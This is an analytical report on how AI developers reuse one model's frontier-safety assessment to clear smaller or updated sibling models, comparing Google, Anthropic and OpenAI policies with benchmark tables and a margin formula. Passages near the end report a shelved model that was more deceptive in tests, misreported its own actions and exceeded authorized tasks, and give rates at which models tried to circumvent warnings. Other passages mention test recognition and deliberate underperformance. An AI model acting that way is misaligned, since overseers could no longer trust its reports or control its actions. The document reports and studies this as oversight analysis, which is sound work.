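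Google's reason for relying on another model's evaluation changed in May 2026. Google had claimed that the smaller model was weaker overall, both for 3 Flash and in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the model "excels at agents and coding" but has no new capabilities or material gains over 3.1 Pro that matter for frontier safety. A model can fit this description and still be stronger overall than 3.1 Pro.

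Google may have changed the wording because it had published version 3.1 a month earlier and was now using its vocabulary. It may also have done so because "less capable" had become hard to defend, since 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on most of the benchmarks in Flash's own card.

The new reason gives a safety argument better support because it compares dangerous capabilities directly, while a general ranking matters only insofar as it predicts them. But anyone could check the old reason against public benchmarks, whereas readers cannot check the new one from the cards, which do not include the comparison in each domain.

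Google made an exception for cyberattacks. It ran additional tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold, and it found both Flash models below the CCL. The extra tests were warranted because the safety-buffer argument no longer applied to cyberattacks. But Google gave no scores and did not say whether the tests resembled the multi-stage attacks it had used for 3 Pro.

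Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) mentions no extra cyber tests, although 3.1 Pro was the reference there too. The omission may be reasonable, because Flash-Lite was much weaker than 3.1 Pro at technical work. It scored 54.0% on Terminal-bench 2.1, which tests coding at a command line, while 3.1 Pro scored 73.8%. Oddly, Google repeated the sentence about excelling "at agents and coding" for Flash-Lite, when it could have called the model less capable.

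### What the benchmark scores show

The scores in the cards show how much the Flash models had advanced relative to their reference model, though they don't measure the framework's domains. The table combines figures from the cards for 3.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite and from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026).

| Benchmark | What it tests | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash |
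|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | 42.6% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software projects | 12% | Not listed | 37% | 49% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 76.2% | 74.0% | 78.4% | 83.0% |
| GDPVal-AA v2 (Elo) | Professional knowledge work | 965 | 1140 | 1349 | 1421 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions | 44.4% | Not listed | 40.2% | Not listed |
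| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 77.1% | Not listed | 72.1% | Not listed |

The card for 3.5 Flash has 13 scores that can be compared with those of 3.1 Pro. 3.5 Flash was ahead on ten and trailed on Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2, and one of two tests of recall from long documents. Two months later, 3.6 Flash was ahead on all ten comparable scores in its card, which no longer included Humanity's Last Exam or ARC-AGI-2. Even so, Google described 3.1 Pro in that card as "the most generally capable model". It may have had Deep Think mode in mind, or kept the sentence from the May card.

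Small differences between these scores mean little. Google listed 3.1 Pro at 70.3% on Terminal-bench 2.1 in May and at 73.8% in July, so a change in the test setup can apparently move a score by several points. Some gaps are far too large to explain that way. 3.6 Flash leads by 456 points on GDPVal-AA, which on the usual Elo scale means judges would prefer its work about 93% of the time.

The MLE-Bench result is the hardest to reconcile with Google's stated reason. 3.6 Flash scored one and a half times as high as 3.1 Pro on this test of machine-learning engineering. In the ordinary sense of the words, that looks like a material increase in performance in AI research, one of the domains outlined in the framework.

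Google has some defenses. The research CCLs concern speeding up AI progress as a whole or replacing entire teams, and a model can become a much better engineer without coming near either. Google also uses a different test, RE-Bench, on which 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, where 1 is the human baseline. That was up from 1.04 for 3 Pro but still below the alert threshold, so there was evidently room for further gains. And if Google was using the glossary's definition, a gain that doesn't put the verdict in doubt isn't "material".

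These are good reasons to think that 3.6 Flash was below the research CCLs, but they are weaker support for the statement that its performance had not materially increased. Google could have settled that question by publishing 3.6 Flash's RE-Bench score alongside 3.1 Pro's.

The DeepSWE result raises a similar question about cyberattacks. A model that completes four times as many long software projects might also get further through a multi-stage attack. In this case, Google tested 3.6 Flash separately rather than relying on the comparison alone.

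The table doesn't settle the question for biological weapons, manipulation or stealth. On Humanity's Last Exam, 3.5 Flash scores lower than 3.1 Pro, which is consistent with its having less scientific knowledge, but general academic questions are a poor substitute for red teaming by biologists.

The earlier "less capable" claims are better supported. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 16.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 44.4% for 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash scored below 3.1 Pro on 12 of the 13 comparable benchmarks in the May card, often by a wide margin. The exception was MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images and text, on which 3 Flash led 81.2% to 80.5%. The reference model for 3 Flash was 3 Pro, which Google says 3.1 Pro significantly outperformed across a range of benchmarks, so the gap between 3 Flash and 3 Pro was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

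### Gemini 3.7 Flash's own assessment

In August 2026, Google ran the full assessment on a Flash model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives no reason for the change. The model was a clear improvement on 3.6 Flash, scoring 65.3% on DeepSWE against 48.6%, and the last full assessment was almost six months old.

Google had also changed its framework since assessing 3.1 Pro, introducing TCLs in April. The cards for 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.6 Flash came out after April but give conclusions only on CCLs. The stealth TCL is nearly identical to an exploratory CCL that Google had used for 3.1 Pro, so those results carry over fairly well. The CBRN TCL had no similar predecessor, and Google's published case for these three models does not cover it.

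| Domain | 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 3.7 Flash (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Below the alert threshold | Reached the alert threshold; below the TCL and CCL |
| Cyberattacks | Reached the alert threshold; below the CCL | Reached the alert threshold; below the CCL |
| Harmful manipulation | Below the alert threshold | Below the alert threshold |
| AI research | Below the alert threshold | Below the alert threshold |
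| Stealth and situational awareness | Below the alert threshold for the exploratory CCLs | Below the TCL |

The main change is in the CBRN domain. In February, Google found that 3.1 Pro gave accurate and actionable information but left out too much detail at critical stages to help attackers significantly. In August, expert red teamers found that 3.7 Flash provided modest uplift over searching the web. Some of them obtained accurate, actionable information for every step of both scenarios tested. Google still placed the model below the CCL because average red-teaming scores were modest and experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

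That reasoning is plausible because the CCL concerns attackers with low to medium resources, who may not know what to ask for. But the verdict then depends on how much guidance such attackers need, which is hard to measure by watching experts.

The CBRN verdicts are also odd when read together. Since the alert threshold is only slightly below the CCL, a model that reaches it would normally have passed the lower TCL already. Yet Google ruled out the TCL "with reasonable confidence", saying the model lacked the expert knowledge and depth to complete "priority harm journeys". Perhaps Google set the alert threshold cautiously low, or tested the two levels on different scenarios. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the outside analysis of the framework, had already criticized Google for distinguishing the TCL from the CCL only by the words "significant" and "severe", without explaining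 the difference in practice.

For cyberattacks, Google reported only that 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. In AI research, the model could complete individual coding tasks but not combine them into a whole research project without human help. In the manipulation studies, it had some influence on people's beliefs and behavior but stayed below the alert threshold. Google said that its test settings may not draw out the model's full ability, and that attackers could use such a model on a larger scale.

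3.7 Flash performed about as well as 3.1 Pro on stealth and better on situational awareness. It could recognize a test environment but could not get around the restrictions there. 3.1 Pro had improved on 3 Pro, solving almost every time three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. The outside analysis also called the definition of this TCL vague and said it was unclear which evaluations would decide whether a model had reached it.

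### Were the earlier inferences right?

The August results support Google's main conclusion about the earlier Flash models. Google built 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash, and the newer model scored higher on almost every benchmark in its card. If 3.7 Flash was below every CCL, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash very probably were too. The result for AI research is especially reassuring because the MLE-Bench scores had made that the most doubtful area. The August assessment also makes it likely that the earlier models were below the CBRN TCL, which Google had not addressed at the time.

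The support for Google's reasoning is weaker. On 21 July, it wrote that 3.6 Flash had no material gains over 3.1 Pro in the framework's domains. Twenty-three days later, it reported that the next Flash model had reached a CBRN alert threshold that 3.1 Pro had not. There are several ways this could have happened:

- The model improved sharply between 3.6 and 3.7. The August card shows moderate gains in biology, from 76.1% to 82.1% on LABBench2, a test based on real research tasks.
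- The improvement had built up over several releases, and 3.6 Flash was already near the alert threshold or past it.
- Google changed its tests or its threshold after February, for example when it adopted version 3.1.

The cards contain no biology scores for 3.1 Pro, so the published figures can't show which of these explanations is right. If 3.6 Flash had reached the alert threshold, Google would have had to assess it more closely and prepare a response plan. The practical damage would have been limited, because Google had strengthened the CBRN and cyber safeguards on 3.6 Flash anyway, but the screening check would have missed the warning that the alert threshold is meant to provide.

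The situational awareness result is also evidence against treating a Pro model as an upper bound on what Flash models can do. By August, a Flash model had surpassed 3.1 Pro in one of the abilities the framework tracks. Google published no such comparison for 3.5 or 3.6 Flash, so an earlier Flash model may already have done so.

Three weeks later, Google went back to relying on another model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) again reports no meaningful new capabilities or material gains in the framework's domains, this time compared with 3.7 Flash, and now concludes that the model was unlikely to reach any TCL or CCL. The comparison is stronger because these two models were more closely related than 3.6 Flash and 3.1 Pro, and because the result for 3.7 Flash was recent.

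The margin was smaller, however, because the reference model had reached the alert threshold in both CBRN and cyber, so the safety-buffer argument applied to neither domain. Google had responded to the same situation in May and July by running extra cyber tests, but it mentions none for 3.8 Flash. It may have run lightweight tests as part of the screening check. If it did not, its conclusion about CBRN and cyber, the two domains with the least room for error, rested entirely on the judgment that 3.8 Flash was not materially better than its predecessor.

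### Gemini 4

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon, the first model of its next generation, on 30 September 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reported that only trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program had access at first. Google published the model card on 13 October, when it opened the model to more customers. This order of events is equally consistent with Google using the exception for low-risk releases and with Google finishing the full assessment before the first release but publishing it later.

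Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon separately, as the rule requires for a new frontier model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the TCLs and CCLs in each domain and includes independent external testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. The CBRN chapter also addresses whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms.

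In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reviewed the card and the 217-page report. He judged Argon much stronger than 3.8 Flash in essentially every way and noted that Google could not rule out various thresholds. He also found Argon much more likely to recognize a test, with unclear effects on the results. He complained that Google compared Argon with 3.8 Flash on some measures and with 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. A developer that can choose the baseline for each measure can make a new model look better, and in a screening check it could use that choice to make a gain look smaller.

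Three more models followed in November. *Google lansează Gemini 4, o familie de patru modele AI*, a Romanian overview of the family from Monitorul de Galati, dates the wider release of Carbon to 10 November, Hydrogen to 12 November and Neon to 18 November. Hydrogen, the fast model for everyday work, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. Argon, the first flagship of the generation, scored 50, so within six weeks of its introduction it no longer clearly outranked the smaller model.

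Google's public statements about these models mostly concern safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Carbon's protections build on Argon's. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Neon keeps "Carbon-level protections" against severe misuse. Such protections aren't evidence that a model's capabilities are below a CCL.

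Whether Carbon needed its own full assessment depends on whether it counts as a new model or a later version of Argon. If it is a later version, Google could not have cleared it for the reason it gave for the Flash models. Google says Carbon is better than its predecessors at finding security flaws and judging whether attackers could exploit them. With its guardrails off, it scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software. That improvement falls in one of the framework's domains, so the need for a full assessment would depend on whether it could undermine the verdict on Argon.

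## What rules and practices do other developers follow?

Google decides whether to retest a later version of a model based on whether it has improved materially since the last full assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used a similar test with a number attached, but the current trigger, in *Version 3.4* (2026), does not include that number. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the question is whether a model might reach a capability threshold at all. A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its obligations under AI laws in California and the European Union.

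| Policy | What triggers action | Compared with | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A model is "notably more capable" | The last model that had a full assessment | Runs a full assessment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, public models | A model is "significantly more capable" | All models whose risks it has publicly analyzed | Publishes an analysis of the model's risks |
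| Anthropic, version 3.4, internal models | Risks from misalignment or automated research could "significantly exceed" earlier ones | All models whose risks it has publicly analyzed | Publishes an analysis within 30 days |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A release has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards don't address | The threshold | Runs automated evaluations and reports to an internal safety group |
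| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A model falls under the legal definitions | No other model | Runs automated evaluations before deployment |

### Anthropic's effective-compute test

Under version 2.2, Anthropic first ran a screening check, which it called a preliminary assessment. A model counted as "notably more capable" if it met either of two conditions:

- On automated tests in risk-relevant domains, it had improved by a factor of four or more in effective compute.
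- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a full assessment. Otherwise, Anthropic wrote, "no further testing is necessary". A sibling of an assessed model could therefore reach customers without its own dangerous-capability evaluation.

Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model, which has finished the main stage of training but not the fine-tuning that follows. An increase by a factor of K means that the model improved as much as if Anthropic had trained the baseline model with K times the computation.

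In an example with invented numbers, a fully assessed model scores 50% on a weighted set of coding and science tests, and each past doubling of training compute has added 4 percentage points. A gain of d points then corresponds to K = 2^(d/4).

- A new model scores 57%. Its gain of 7 points gives K = 2^1.75 ≈ 3.4, so it doesn't need a full assessment.
- Another model scores 59%. Its gain of 9 points gives K = 2^2.25 ≈ 4.8, so it does.

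The threshold is 58%, two doublings above the baseline. The model that scored 57% could have used 3.4 times the computation, or 1.7 times as much with algorithms twice as efficient.

Suppose Anthropic trains the 57% model further to reason through problems step by step, and its score rises to 70%. On the same scale, the total gain of 20 points would correspond to K = 2^5 = 32. But the test still gives 3.4, because Anthropic defined the measure on pretrained models and planned to track it during pretraining. If this happens within two months of the last full assessment, the model meets neither condition and would get a full assessment only if the officer chose to require one.

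Anthropic knew about this gap, and counted fine-tuning in calendar time because it had no metric for the gains it produced. The gap was widening. A month before version 2.2 took effect, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing better models more often than ever.

Averaging can also hide a gain. If coding makes up 80% of the score and science 20%, a model that gains 5 points in coding and 15 in science gains only 7 overall (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15). It stays under the line even though its science score has risen by the equivalent of almost four doublings.

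But the rule had strengths. Like Google, Anthropic always compared a model with the last one it had fully assessed. It also built a margin into the full assessment to cover the untested models that followed. To pass, a model had to be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible post-training techniques, and evaluators had to forecast how much results would improve before the next round. If a model was barely below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. Google's safety buffer has the same purpose.

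### Anthropic's current rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February, introduced Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes these every three to six months, and they cover all its public models. Under version 3.4, it also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research. Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for "significantly" and decides itself whether a model qualifies.

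Anthropic has also changed what the trigger is used for. Under version 2.2, it determined whether Anthropic had to run a full assessment, but it now determines whether the company must publish an analysis before the next Risk Report.

A new model in Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller, faster models, would trigger a separate analysis only if it were significantly more capable than every model already analyzed, including the largest. In practice, Anthropic would analyze it in the next Risk Report.

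An Anthropic model could be in public use for about seven months before a Risk Report covered it. A report covers models released by a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a model the day after that date, the report would leave it out, and the next one might not appear for another six months. Version 3.0 instead required a report to cover every model that was public when the report came out. The delay applies only to Risk Reports, which Anthropic contrasts with system cards, the documents that come with new models.

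When the report appears, it must include evaluations and their results for each model it covers. Anthropic can analyze similar models together, and so argue from one model to another, but it must give "appropriate justification for any such groupings". For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends a looser rule, under which one analysis could cover "a broad category of models" so that each release doesn't need a new one.

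The new baseline has a weakness that the old one did not. A model now counts as a reference once Anthropic has publicly analyzed its risks, for example in a system card, even if it never had a full assessment. Suppose Anthropic releases three updates, each with twice the effective compute of the one before, and discusses each update's risks in its system card. The last update has eight times the effective compute of the original model but only twice that of its predecessor. Version 2.2 would have required a full assessment of the second update, but under version 3.4 possibly none of the three would count as significantly more capable. The Risk Reports partly offset this weakness, because Anthropic must still present evaluation evidence every few months.

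For models used only inside the company, Anthropic's trigger is based on risk instead of capability. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks significantly beyond those it has already analyzed. A trigger based on risk fits the purpose better because a model can become riskier without becoming more capable, for instance by becoming more willing to deceive its overseers.

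These determinations don't routinely require outside review. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report. External review is mandatory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which receives the unredacted reports, asks for it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits information important for judging the risk. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes".

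### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report describes the protections against a given risk and how well they work. OpenAI gives four examples of what the framework covers:

- every frontier model it plans to release outside the company;
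- any agentic system, including a significant internal one, that substantially extends the capability frontier;
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

When a predecessor came close to a threshold, comparing a new model with the threshold works better than comparing it with the predecessor. If the threshold is 100 on some capability scale and the predecessor scored 98, a sibling that scores 101 is only 3% better, so a rule triggered by "notable" or "significant" gains could miss it. OpenAI's rule should cover it, since any sibling of a model that scored 98 has a plausible chance of reaching 100.

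OpenAI's rule saves work when models are far below the threshold. For example, a model that scores 20 when its predecessor scored 5 has improved greatly but may still be far from dangerous. Anthropic's old rule would probably have required a full assessment of such a model, but OpenAI's would not. To apply its rule, however, OpenAI has to know roughly how far the reference model is from the threshold, and it acknowledges that one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's ability.

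By default, OpenAI relies on the earlier result when it distills, fine-tunes or quantizes a model that was below the High threshold. The new model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Quantizing a model means storing its weights with less numerical precision, which makes it cheaper to run.

Quantization, distillation and fine-tuning differ in how likely they are to create a new dangerous ability. Quantization is unlikely to create one because it throws information away. A distilled model learns from the reference model's answers, so it is less likely to greatly surpass that model, though other training data can add to what it learns. Fine-tuning is the least reassuring of the three because developers use it to give models abilities they lacked.

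Read literally, the word "unexpectedly" also excludes a distilled model from the rule if OpenAI predicted its large gain, although the model might still be covered as a frontier model. OpenAI has to measure something to discover an unexpected gain, but the framework does not specify what to measure, and it leaves unclear cases to the company's Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI runs automated tests of dangerous capabilities, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model its framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold" set in advance. If the model stays below those thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study.

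OpenAI's automated evaluations give a covered sibling model a test of its own that takes little effort to run. They are meant to track the dangerous capabilities themselves, whereas Google's screening check relies on general benchmarks and makes lightweight dangerous-capability tests optional. OpenAI still carries some evidence over from one model to another, because it plans to run deep dives only periodically, to validate the automated tests. A deep dive on a flagship may show that a model with a certain score gives an attacker little real help. When OpenAI applies that finding to a smaller model, it assumes that the same score means the same thing there.

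The Frontier Governance Framework is stricter than the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model covered by the Frontier Governance Framework before deployment, whether or not the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. The framework also sets a lower bar for harm, counting a contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

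OpenAI lists "insights from other deployed models" among the evidence it may use in its risk analysis under this framework, so a reference model's results supplement a model's own tests rather than replace them. OpenAI also writes that some evaluations can show that a model has not reached a new threshold but cannot show that it has. These evaluations suit small models well. In the past, when the results left the question open, OpenAI treated the model as having crossed the threshold.

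Harmful manipulation is an exception. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than evaluations before release, so a sibling model may have no pre-release manipulation result, either its own or one from a related model.

Outsiders can't always see how OpenAI has applied these rules. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to publish results for "major deployments", so it can release a minor update without explaining why its earlier conclusion still holds. The rules may also change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework. Free Press Journal reported in August 2026 that the company was applying tougher safeguards than before when it scaled up post-training, the stage of development that Anthropic's effective-compute measure missed.

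Meta's framework covers only models that exceed the frontier, so a planned model can drop out of scope when a competitor releases a stronger one, even if its own capabilities haven't changed. A smaller model from the same family as Meta's best would almost never be covered. This rule makes sense if the concern is how much danger Meta adds to what already exists, but being out of scope doesn't show that a model is below a dangerous level.

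### Three ways to reuse a result

Developers may use any of three arguments to rely on one model's assessment for another. They may infer that the smaller model is below a threshold because the larger one is, or treat the smaller model as dangerous because the larger one is above the threshold. Or they may point out that the two products are the same underlying model.

The first two arguments could apply to verdicts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July. The family has three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a capable lower-cost model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but found that none reached High in AI self-improvement.

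A sound finding that Sol is below the self-improvement threshold would be good evidence that Terra and Luna are too, since OpenAI presents Sol as the strongest of the three. Google used the same reasoning when it relied on its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro to clear Gemini 3 Flash. However, any mistake in the original assessment would carry over to the models cleared this way. If evaluators failed to draw out the strongest model's full ability, every verdict that depends on that assessment could be wrong, and the developer would release all the models without the safeguards they need.

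**When the larger model is above the threshold,** wrongly classifying its sibling as High does less harm than wrongly classifying it as safe. If Luna were below High for biology, OpenAI's classification would cause some unnecessary refusals and access limits, but it wouldn't expose anyone to a dangerous model without safeguards. A developer can therefore reasonably classify a sibling as High on weaker evidence than it would need to classify one as safe.

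However, OpenAI described the safeguards as "adapted to each model's capability profile", so they are not simply copies of Sol's. This makes sense, because a weaker model may not need every restriction. But if OpenAI relaxes a safeguard for Luna because Luna is less capable, it is again relying on a claim that the smaller model can't do something, and the safety of that decision depends on how well it has measured Luna's capabilities.

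GPT-5.5 may also be a better reference for Terra than Sol is. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that Terra performs competitively with the older GPT-5.5 at half the cost. Comparison with a model of similar strength can be more informative than comparison with a much stronger one, particularly when a developer has to decide which safeguards to keep. Thezvi also complains that OpenAI's system cards leave out many things that Anthropic's include, which makes these choices harder to check.

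Developers face the same question when they update a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* classifies new versions of Sol and Luna as High in the same two domains. The July versions remained in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work, so customers had two versions of each model at once. Keeping the High classification was cautious, but OpenAI needed new evidence to conclude that neither new version reached High in self-improvement, because an update can add capability.

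A High classification also leaves open whether the model has reached the next level. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if the company couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards and ran a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need the next level of protection. The equivalent step for a sibling at OpenAI's High level is to rule out Critical.

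Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards. Because the weights are the same, capability results for one carry over almost automatically to the other, but evidence about safeguards does not. For example, a test showing that a filter blocks requests for help with a pathogen doesn't apply to a version without the filter. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reflected this difference by requiring the company to show that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance before it gave trusted users a version with reduced safeguards.

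A model may need new capability tests when users gain more control over it, even if its weights haven't changed. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluations should match the access that attackers will have, including fine-tuning if the company releases the weights. Results for a model available only through ChatGPT may therefore not apply if people can download it. Anthropic likewise warned that red-teaming tests may be impossible to pass if a developer releases the weights, because fine-tuning can easily remove the safeguards being tested.

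### GPT-6.1 Sol and the shelved Astra

In autumn 2026, OpenAI released a mid-range model just after rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra, the flagship with the same version number. It announced on 28 September that it would not release Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Astra was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

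GPT-6.1 Sol came out the next day, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* reported. This is consistent with OpenAI's decision to reject Astra for its propensities, because a smaller model from the same generation can behave better. For the same reason, OpenAI couldn't use one model's alignment results to judge the other and had to test Sol's behavior separately.

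Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives some of the results. Its "Astra" appears to be GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI released in early September, not the shelved version.

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a computer-use safety stress test | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to circumvent a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

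In the 6.1 generation, Sol clearly improved on its predecessor, although it still tried to get around a warning in nearly a quarter of cases. OpenAI observed no attempts by Sol to bypass an automated safety reviewer. Astra, by contrast, behaved worse than its predecessor. The larger model in the table was also the better behaved of the two, so size alone would have been a poor guide to either model's propensity to misbehave.

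OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. GPT-6.1 Sol matched Astra on the coding benchmark DeepSWE at about a fifth of the cost, and came within 2.1 percentage points of it on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. On a science benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol more than doubled GPT-6 Sol's score but remained behind Astra. These tests don't establish whether GPT-6.1 Sol had a dangerous level of capability.

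Sol is so close to Astra, a Critical model, in coding that it surely has a plausible chance of being Critical itself. Under OpenAI's rule, Sol would need its own assessment unless Astra's Safeguards Report already addressed the risk. Sol's good coding scores don't prove that it could find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, as Astra had done, but they make it hard to argue that Sol was safe merely because it was smaller.

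OpenAI's later documents relate sibling models closely to their flagships, but in different ways. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, assesses GPT-6.1 Terra and supplements the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from September. The addendum has sections on Terra's resistance to jailbreaks, its hallucinations and its respect for warnings. Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, so Astra's capability results could justify strong safeguards for Terra but could not show that Terra was below that threshold.

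OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers both a flagship and a mid-range model, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its preparedness assessment addresses all three tracked categories. It lists biology evaluations for both the High and Critical levels, but the cybersecurity evaluations that inform the classification concern only Critical.

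## What must be true for one model's result to cover another?

When a developer clears one model based on another model's result, it relies on an argument with four premises, although model cards usually give only the conclusion. The argument must hold separately in each risk domain, because a model could be harmless in biology and dangerous in cyberattacks.

### The four premises

For any one domain, the premises are:

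1. The reference model's true capability is below the threshold.
2. The sibling's capability in that domain is no higher than the reference model's, or it is higher by less than the distance between the reference model and the threshold.
3. The developer compared both models under the conditions in which people will use the sibling. These include its tools, reasoning effort, context length (how much text it can take in at once), input types and fine-tuning access.
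4. The threshold captures what makes a model dangerous in that domain.

If the first three premises are true, the sibling is below the threshold. The fourth is also needed to conclude that the sibling can't contribute substantially to severe harm.

The conclusion fails if any premise is false. The examples below use an invented scale from 0 to 100 with a threshold of 60.

Suppose evaluators never let the reference model run code, so they miss much of what it can do. It scores 42, but its true capability is 66. A sibling that is 3 points weaker has a true capability of 63. The developer compared the two models accurately, but both are above the threshold.

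Even a correct assessment of the reference model doesn't cover a sibling that has gained too much capability. If the reference model's true capability is 50 and the developer trains the sibling on a large collection of security reports, the sibling might reach 62, a gain of 12 points when the margin allowed only 10.

An accurate comparison between two models can stop holding when the conditions of use change. Suppose the reference model scores 50 and its sibling 47 when both answer questions in a chat window. The developer then lets customers fine-tune the sibling, and one of them raises its score to 61. Better tools, longer reasoning or a context long enough to hold a whole program could have a similar effect. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by testing models with the tools and computation that people will probably use with them. For a cheap, fast sibling, such tests may need to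 include long automated runs that few customers would pay for with the flagship.

Finally, the threshold itself may not cover every serious danger. A cyber threshold might concern only whether a model can give an unskilled attacker the abilities of a skilled one. The sibling could fall below that threshold, as the developer claimed, and still do great harm because it is cheap enough for criminals to run thousands of mediocre attacks at once. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lists this as an open problem and says that measures of uplift should also account for larger or more frequent attacks.

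### The margin as a calculation

Developers can't observe true capability. They have test scores and estimates of how wrong those scores might be. Let:

- M be the reference model's measured score,
- U be the most by which the tests could have understated its ability (under-elicitation),
- D be the estimated difference between the models, which is negative if the sibling is weaker,
- E be the largest likely error in that estimate,
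- T be the threshold.

The reference model's true capability is then at most M + U, and the sibling exceeds it by at most D + E. The developer can clear the sibling if

M + U + D + E < T.

Suppose the threshold is 60 and the alert threshold is 50. The reference model scored 42, and its evaluators may have missed up to 10 points of ability. The sibling appears to be 3 points weaker, with an error of up to 5 points. The upper bound for the sibling is therefore 42 + 10 − 3 + 5 = 54.

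The sibling is therefore below the threshold, but by only 6 points once the developer allows for hidden ability and error. The raw scores put it at 39, which is 21 points below.

The upper bound is also above the alert threshold, so the 10-point safety buffer is no longer large enough. A successor that gained 10 points could reach 64. The developer has grounds to release this sibling but not to assume that the next version will also be safe.

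A developer might argue that the buffer is also meant to absorb under-elicitation, so the score to compare with the alert threshold is 42 − 3 + 5 = 44. The same 10 points would then have to cover both hidden ability and future progress, and 10 points of hidden ability would leave none for future progress.

Rearranging the inequality gives the largest difference a developer can accept:

D < T − M − U − E = 60 − 42 − 10 − 5 = 3.

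With these numbers, the developer could clear a sibling that appeared stronger than the reference model, as long as the estimated gain was under 3 points. This limit would be one way to quantify Google's idea of a "material" increase, since a gain of 3 points or more would undermine the original verdict. If the reference model had scored 50 instead of 42, the developer could clear only siblings that appeared more than 5 points weaker. The sibling in the example appeared only 3 points weaker, so its upper bound would be 62 and the developer could not clear it.

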